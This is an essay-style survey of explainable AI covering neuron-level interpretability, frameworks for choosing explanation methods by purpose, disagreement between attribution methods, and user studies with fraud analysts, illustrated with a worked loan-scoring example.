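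Critics doubt that this brings a full understanding much closer. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings.

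Even if most neurons are readable, there may be too many of them to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models needed for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons. Nyrup and Robinson call this obstacle complexity. AI agents that can read millions of neurons might reduce it, but people would then depend on the agents' summaries and need some way to check them.

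Researchers have also begun to test readable neurons in the way that Nanda and colleagues recommend. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used these neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as methods that need training for changing a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. A developer who has labelled examples of harmful text is therefore usually better off training a classifier. Neurons are more attractive to a developer without such examples, because they need no training or labels.

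## Choosing a method for a purpose

The best explanation depends on its purpose, so a lender or hospital that has to explain an AI system needs a way to choose an XAI method for that purpose.

### Working back from the goal

In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) treats XAI methods as means to ends. Anyone who proposes a method has to say what it explains (the topic), to whom (the stakeholder), why (the goal) and how (the instrument). The topic is the part of the system that needs explaining, such as one prediction, whereas van Fraassen uses "topic" for a proposition. The account rests on the rule that people ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers their end. So we should begin with the goal, ask what explanation would further it, and only then look for an instrument that produces that explanation.

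Choosing explanations by purpose improves on schemes that assign them by role, because the same person can want different explanations. Buchholz imagines a loan applicant interested in machine learning who wants to know both why the bank made its decision and how its system works internally.

The goal can also rule out a method that suits the person and the topic. Buchholz considers counterfactual explanations a good means of contesting a decision but a bad means of getting a better one next time. Karimi and colleagues had objected that counterfactuals ignore the causal relationships that affect what happens when people act on them. In the loan example, the counterfactual for income implied that the refused applicant needed 50 thousand instead of 40. But if the debt ratio of 45 per cent is the share of income that goes on repayments, the applicant repays 18 thousand a year, and earning more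 also lowers the ratio. At an income of just over 44.5 thousand, the ratio is about 40.4 per cent and the score reaches 0, which is enough for approval. The counterfactual is true of the formula, but an applicant who relied on it would seek more than twice the extra income they need.

Buchholz concludes that nobody should use counterfactuals for this goal. That seems too strong, since a lender that knows how the ratio depends on income can correct the advice. People also can't learn from the rule which methods further which goals, so they have to test the methods.

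Buchholz complained in 2022 that neither the GDPR nor the draft AI Act specified what an explanation was supposed to achieve. The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled that an explanation of an automated credit decision must enable the person affected to understand and challenge the result.

### Sorting explanations by what they help to change

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, starts from the idea that a cause is something we can manipulate to change its effect. Explanations differ in what they help us change, and Yao distinguishes four types:

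- A diagnostic explanation identifies what in the model led to a particular output, such as the applicant's debt ratio.
- An expectation explanation describes how the model behaves in general. In the loan model, each missed payment always costs 0.8 points.
- An explication makes an output understandable to a particular person, for instance in a clear refusal letter.
- A role explanation justifies using the model in its social setting. The bank might describe who reviews the model's decisions and who can overrule them.

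None of these replaces the others. Learning that a qualified doctor wrote a prescription doesn't show that it was the right one, and a clear letter is no use if its description of the model is wrong. Yao also compares XAI to an air crash investigation. The flight recorder may show what happened on board, but investigators must also look at maintenance, training and regulation to prevent another accident.

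Yao classifies LIME and Shapley values as diagnostic explanations, which are supposed to expose mechanisms inside the model. This overstates what they reveal, because both can work from inputs and outputs alone. Yao's four types of explanation are most useful for noticing that a goal needs more than one explanation, while Buchholz's questions are better for choosing a method once the goal is clear.

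### A procedure in six steps

Combining these two accounts with those of van Fraassen and of Nyrup and Robinson gives the following procedure:

1. Name the person who is asking and the decision they have to make. If a test or better data would serve that decision as well as an explanation, use those.
2. State the question with its contrast, such as "why did you refuse me rather than approve me?"
3. Decide what needs explaining. It may be one output, the whole model, its training, the software around it or the part of the world it represents.
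4. Decide what the explanation must get right and what it may simplify.
5. Choose the simplest method that answers the question with that accuracy.
6. Test whether people decide better with the explanation than with the output alone.

| Purpose | Question | Method to try first | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest a decision | Why did you refuse me rather than approve me, and on what data? | A list of the data used, with the effect of correcting each item | Do people find errors that researchers planted in their files? |
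| Succeed next time | Which changes within my power would bring approval rather than refusal? | Counterfactuals that allow for one change affecting another | Do people who follow the advice get approved? |
| Decide whether to follow advice | Why follow this advice rather than override it? | The system's record on similar cases, and reasons the user can check | Do users follow right advice and reject wrong advice, counting the cost of each error? |
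| Find a fault | Why does the system do this rather than what it should? | Experiments that change one thing at a time, and tracing errors to the data | Do investigators find planted faults, and does the repair work on new cases? |
| Learn about the world | Why does this happen to some people rather than others? | Attribution to suggest a hypothesis | Does the hypothesis hold in new data or an experiment? |

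The methods in the table are starting points. If experiments on a model's inputs don't reveal the cause of a fault, for example, a developer may need to look inside the model.

### Four askers and a blank record

Suppose the lender's software enters one missed payment whenever an applicant's payment record is blank. The refused applicant has never missed a payment, but the record was blank, so the formula received a 1. If it had received a 0, the lender would have approved the loan. The formula worked as intended.

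The applicant wants to contest the refusal, and the lender's data wrongly include one missed payment. A letter that gave only the two largest attribution scores, for debt ratio and income, would hide this error, as would advice to earn more. A letter that listed the data would let the applicant spot the error, and the counterfactual for missed payments would show that correcting it reverses the decision. The letter must report the data and the counterfactual exactly, but it can leave out how the lender trained the model.

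The loan officer has to decide whether to follow the advice to refuse. Attribution scores would make a missed payment look like a minor factor and give the officer no reason to doubt it. The model's overall accuracy wouldn't help much either. If its advice is right for 90 per cent of applicants with complete records and 50 per cent of those with blank ones, and 5 per cent of records are blank, its overall accuracy is still 88 per cent. The officer needs the two rates separately, and a display that marks any value the software filled in, so they know when to check the record.

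The developer wants to know why applicants with blank payment records score lower than otherwise identical applicants with clean ones. The formula, a surrogate and even a perfectly faithful attribution can't answer this, because they only explain what happens after the model receives a 1. Yao points out that a model usually runs inside other software, and here the fault lies in that software. The developer can find it by submitting the same application three times, with the payment record blank, then 0, then 1. The scores are −0.5, 0.3 and −0.5, so the software is treating a blank as a missed payment. Replacing blanks with 0 would also be a guess, so the lender should obtain the missing records or send these cases to a person.

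An economist studying credit wants to know why some borrowers default rather than repay, and might use the model to learn how much missed payments matter. The answer will be wrong if the lender's past data contain the same fault. For example, the data might show one missed payment each for 1,000 past borrowers. Of these, 400 really missed one, and 30 per cent of them defaulted. The other 600 had blank records, and 10 per cent of them defaulted. Together that makes 180 defaults, a rate of 18 per cent, so a missed payment looks much less serious than it is.

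Removing the blank records would correct the rate but not reveal the cause. Losing a job may cause people both to miss a payment and to default later. To find out whether a late payment itself leads to default, perhaps through fees, the economist could study customers whose payments were late only because of a computer failure at their bank. No XAI method applied to the lender's model can replace that evidence.

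### When attribution methods disagree

Attribution methods applied to the same output often rank its inputs differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements between them.

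The data scientists cared mainly about which inputs came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

Others also require the shared inputs to have the same rank or the same sign, or compare the order of all the inputs.

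In the loan model, methods can give different results without any of them being wrong. The gradient measures how much the score changes when an input rises by one unit. Gradient × Input multiplies this by the applicant's value for that input. SHAP, with the average applicant as its reference, divides the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score among the inputs.

| Method | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Top-ranked input |
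|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.8 | Missed payments |
| Gradient × Input | +2.0 | −2.7 | −0.8 | Debt ratio |
| SHAP | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 | Debt ratio |

The gradient ranks missed payments first, while the other two methods rank them last, and its ranking has a correlation of −0.5 with theirs. The signs also differ, because the applicant's income raises the score compared with having no income but lowers it compared with the average. All nine numbers are correct. The gradient's ranking also depends on the units. If the lender measured income in hundreds of thousands, income would have a weight of 5 and rank first.

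One of the data scientists had seen two explanations of a loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial and another in which it counted against the denial. The data scientist concluded that the prediction was trustworthy only on the first explanation, but would first need to know what each method compared the applicant with.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on real data. For a neural network trained on COMPAS criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which have 20 inputs instead of 7. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top words at the same rank.

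Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to explain, so methods may produce explanations that are false in different ways. That may be part of the reason, but the COMPAS results suggest that the methods also measure different things, so their results are answers to different questions, as in the loan model. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, both measure sensitivity, and they agreed strongly. Gradient × Input and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a reference input, both measure contribution, and they also agreed strongly. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

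Two explanations conflict only if they make incompatible claims about the same thing. Suppose an analyst runs LIME twice on the refused applicant, with different random samples, and gets weights for income of 0.05 and 0.09. Both runs estimate how much the score rises with each extra thousand of income, so at least one is wrong. The analyst can test them by raising the income by 10 thousand and rerunning the model. The score rises by 0.5, as the first weight implies. If no such test could favor one explanation over the other, the choice between them should depend on the question being asked.

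Few practitioners seem to work this way. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half from universities, pairs of explanations that disagreed to varying degrees. Many chose a method because of its theory or publication date, or because its result matched their intuition. Of the 14 who had encountered such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules such as using a favourite method, five had no way of resolving them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

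*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods give more similar explanations of them. This would not solve the problem, because the agreement would be partly a product of training and therefore weaker evidence that the explanations are right.

### Testing on the decision itself

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three levels at which researchers can evaluate explanations:

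- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a property such as faithfulness by computer.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output.
- Application-grounded evaluation has the people who do a job use the explanations to do it.

The first two are cheaper, but success at them doesn't guarantee success at the third. Two experiments on credit card fraud show that even a study with real experts can give misleading results if it changes the conditions they work under.

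In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional analysts who review purchases from an online retailer. A model scores each purchase for risk, and the analysts decide most of the cases in which the model is uncertain. They first saw only the purchase data, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation of the score from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method. The score made them faster but less accurate, and the explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy. That recovery was not statistically significant, although the later study describes it as significant.

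Half of the purchases in this experiment were fraudulent, far more than the analysts would normally see. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and the actual fraud rate of 15 per cent. They let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. They also used 500 purchases in each condition instead of 200 or 300, and added two placebo conditions, one with explanations that listed randomly chosen inputs and one with explanations that listed irrelevant inputs, such as the last digits of an internet address.

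Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. They assumed that a missed fraud cost three times the value of the purchase and that blocking an honest customer cost 0.8 times that value. The second figure combined a 50 per cent chance of losing the sale with a 10 per cent chance of losing future sales worth three times the purchase.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 (%) | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 (%) | Revenue lost, 2022 (%) | Seconds per case, 2022 |
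|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0 | 59.5 | 76.6 | 9.5 | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0 | 44.6 | 82.2 | 8.9 | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7 | 45.7 | 81.9 | 9.7 | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 43.0 | 80.9 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6 | 50.3 | 83.2 | 11.6 | 57.7 |
| With random inputs | – | – | 82.7 | 9.0 | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant inputs | – | – | 81.2 | 9.7 | 62.2 |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy or revenue over the score alone, and the placebos did about as well as the real ones. SHAP and TreeInterpreter also made the analysts significantly slower. Yet they felt better informed with explanations. They were sure of 24 per cent of their decisions with the score alone and 36 per cent with LIME, which had the worst revenue figure in the table.

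The choice of performance measure matters as much as the fraud rate. Approving every purchase would be right 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if all purchases had the same value, this policy would lose 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 out of a possible 0.85 × 4 = 3.4, or about 13 per cent of revenue, which is worse than any result in the table. The 4 is the sale itself plus future sales worth three times as much.

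The lower fraud rate accounts for only part of the difference between the studies. With data alone, the analysts in the first study caught 36 per cent of the frauds and blocked 16 per cent of the honest purchases. The same behaviour at a fraud rate of 15 per cent would give an accuracy of 77 per cent, close to what the second study found. With the score, the same calculation gives 72 per cent, but the second study measured 82 per cent. The score's apparent harm in 2021 may therefore have been partly due to chance.

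Both studies had only three analysts, who saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. The analysts also had little time to learn to use the explanations. Even so, the second study is the better guide for this retailer, which would have no good reason to add any of the three explanations to its screens.

In interviews, the analysts had instead asked for explanations they could check against other data and for information about how accurate similar explanations had been. A designer who started with the decision the analysts had to make might have built these first.

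### Guides to choosing by use case

Recent guides match methods to uses more explicitly. Dhar and colleagues sort methods by whether they explain one output or the whole model, whether they describe behaviour or internal mechanisms, and how much access to the model they need. They recommend SHAP and LIME for developers and auditors, and counterfactuals for people who use a system's outputs or are affected by them. Had the retailer followed that advice, it would have avoided the methods that failed. But Dhar and colleagues illustrate their process with an imagined case, so nobody yet knows whether counterfactuals would help fraud analysts.

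Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration propose a scorecard for explanations in medical imaging. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, ask developers to state the audience, the task and the known failures of an explanation method, and then to measure four things:

- consistency, whether similar images get similar explanations;
- plausibility, whether the explanation matches what an expert would point to;
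- fidelity, whether it matches how the model works;
- usefulness, whether it helps people do the task.

The researchers tried the scorecard on heatmaps for a model that detects breast lesions, using 150 synthetic X-ray images, half of them with a lesion. The heatmaps changed noticeably when they lowered the radiation dose or rotated the image, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. One heatmap method, Ablation CAM, marked the lesions much better than another, Eigen CAM.

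The scorecard makes it harder to promote a heatmap without saying who should use it and for what. But how much each criterion matters depends on the purpose. A developer looking for a fault needs fidelity, and a high score for plausibility could count against a method. If the model relies on a hospital tag, a faithful heatmap will highlight the tag rather than the lesion. Lago and colleagues designed the scorecard for clinicians, for whom usefulness matters most, but their case study measured every criterion except usefulness.

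### When something other than an explanation works better

The first step of the procedure allows for the possibility that nobody needs an explanation. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that this is often the case:

1. Words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms.
2. People usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination.
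3. There are other ways to achieve those ends.
4. So when people call opacity the problem, they mistake one possible solution for the problem and overlook the others.

Krishnan also doubts that describing how a network works would justify its outputs, and compares this to a person who is asked for their reasons and describes how their neurons are firing (quoted in Pedeferri 2021, a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*).

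The loan example supports much of this. Three test applications revealed the blank-record fault when a complete explanation of the formula didn't. A regulator who suspects discrimination can compare decisions on matched applications, and the economist needs better data. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* takes a similar pragmatist approach to medicine, where opacity matters insofar as it could prevent a model from working on new patients or doctors from using it well. On this view, XAI is one remedy and should be compared with evidence of reliability and with models that are readable from the start.

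Research on language models needs the same comparison. *Pando* (2026) warns that a benchmark can credit interpretability tools with information that an investigator could have got just by prompting the model.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, reply that Krishnan's conclusion is "too quick". Understanding a model may be valuable in itself, and it may be useful for many ends, as money is. The comparison with money is the stronger point. People save money partly because they don't know what they will need, and a developer who understands a model is better prepared for faults that nobody has thought to test for. But understanding takes time and labour, so this is a reason to seek some understanding, but not to demand it for every decision.

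Buchholz accepts that explanations serve further goals and thinks the means-end account can accommodate Krishnan by including those goals. This works only in part, because Buchholz works back from a goal to an explanation and then to an XAI method, so the account never leads to using a test or a better data set instead of an explanation.

Counterfactual explanations can also help auditors test whether a model is sensitive to a particular input. *XAudit* (2022) finds that they can greatly reduce the number of queries auditors need. For a model that adds up its inputs, a counterfactual giving the smallest change that reverses a decision shows which inputs matter and how much.

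Outsiders who can't query the model are in a weaker position. According to *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), when a model has many input features, an explanation of a single decision often holds only for inputs extremely close to the original. Applicants who pooled the explanations they received might therefore be unable to establish how such a model treats people in general.

Krishnan's argument works best for people who want a system to be accurate or fair and have the access to test it, and less well for someone who is entitled to reasons. The lender could use test applications to find the blank-record fault and correct it for everyone who applies later, but the refused applicant wouldn't know that a blank record was the reason unless the lender explained the refusal.
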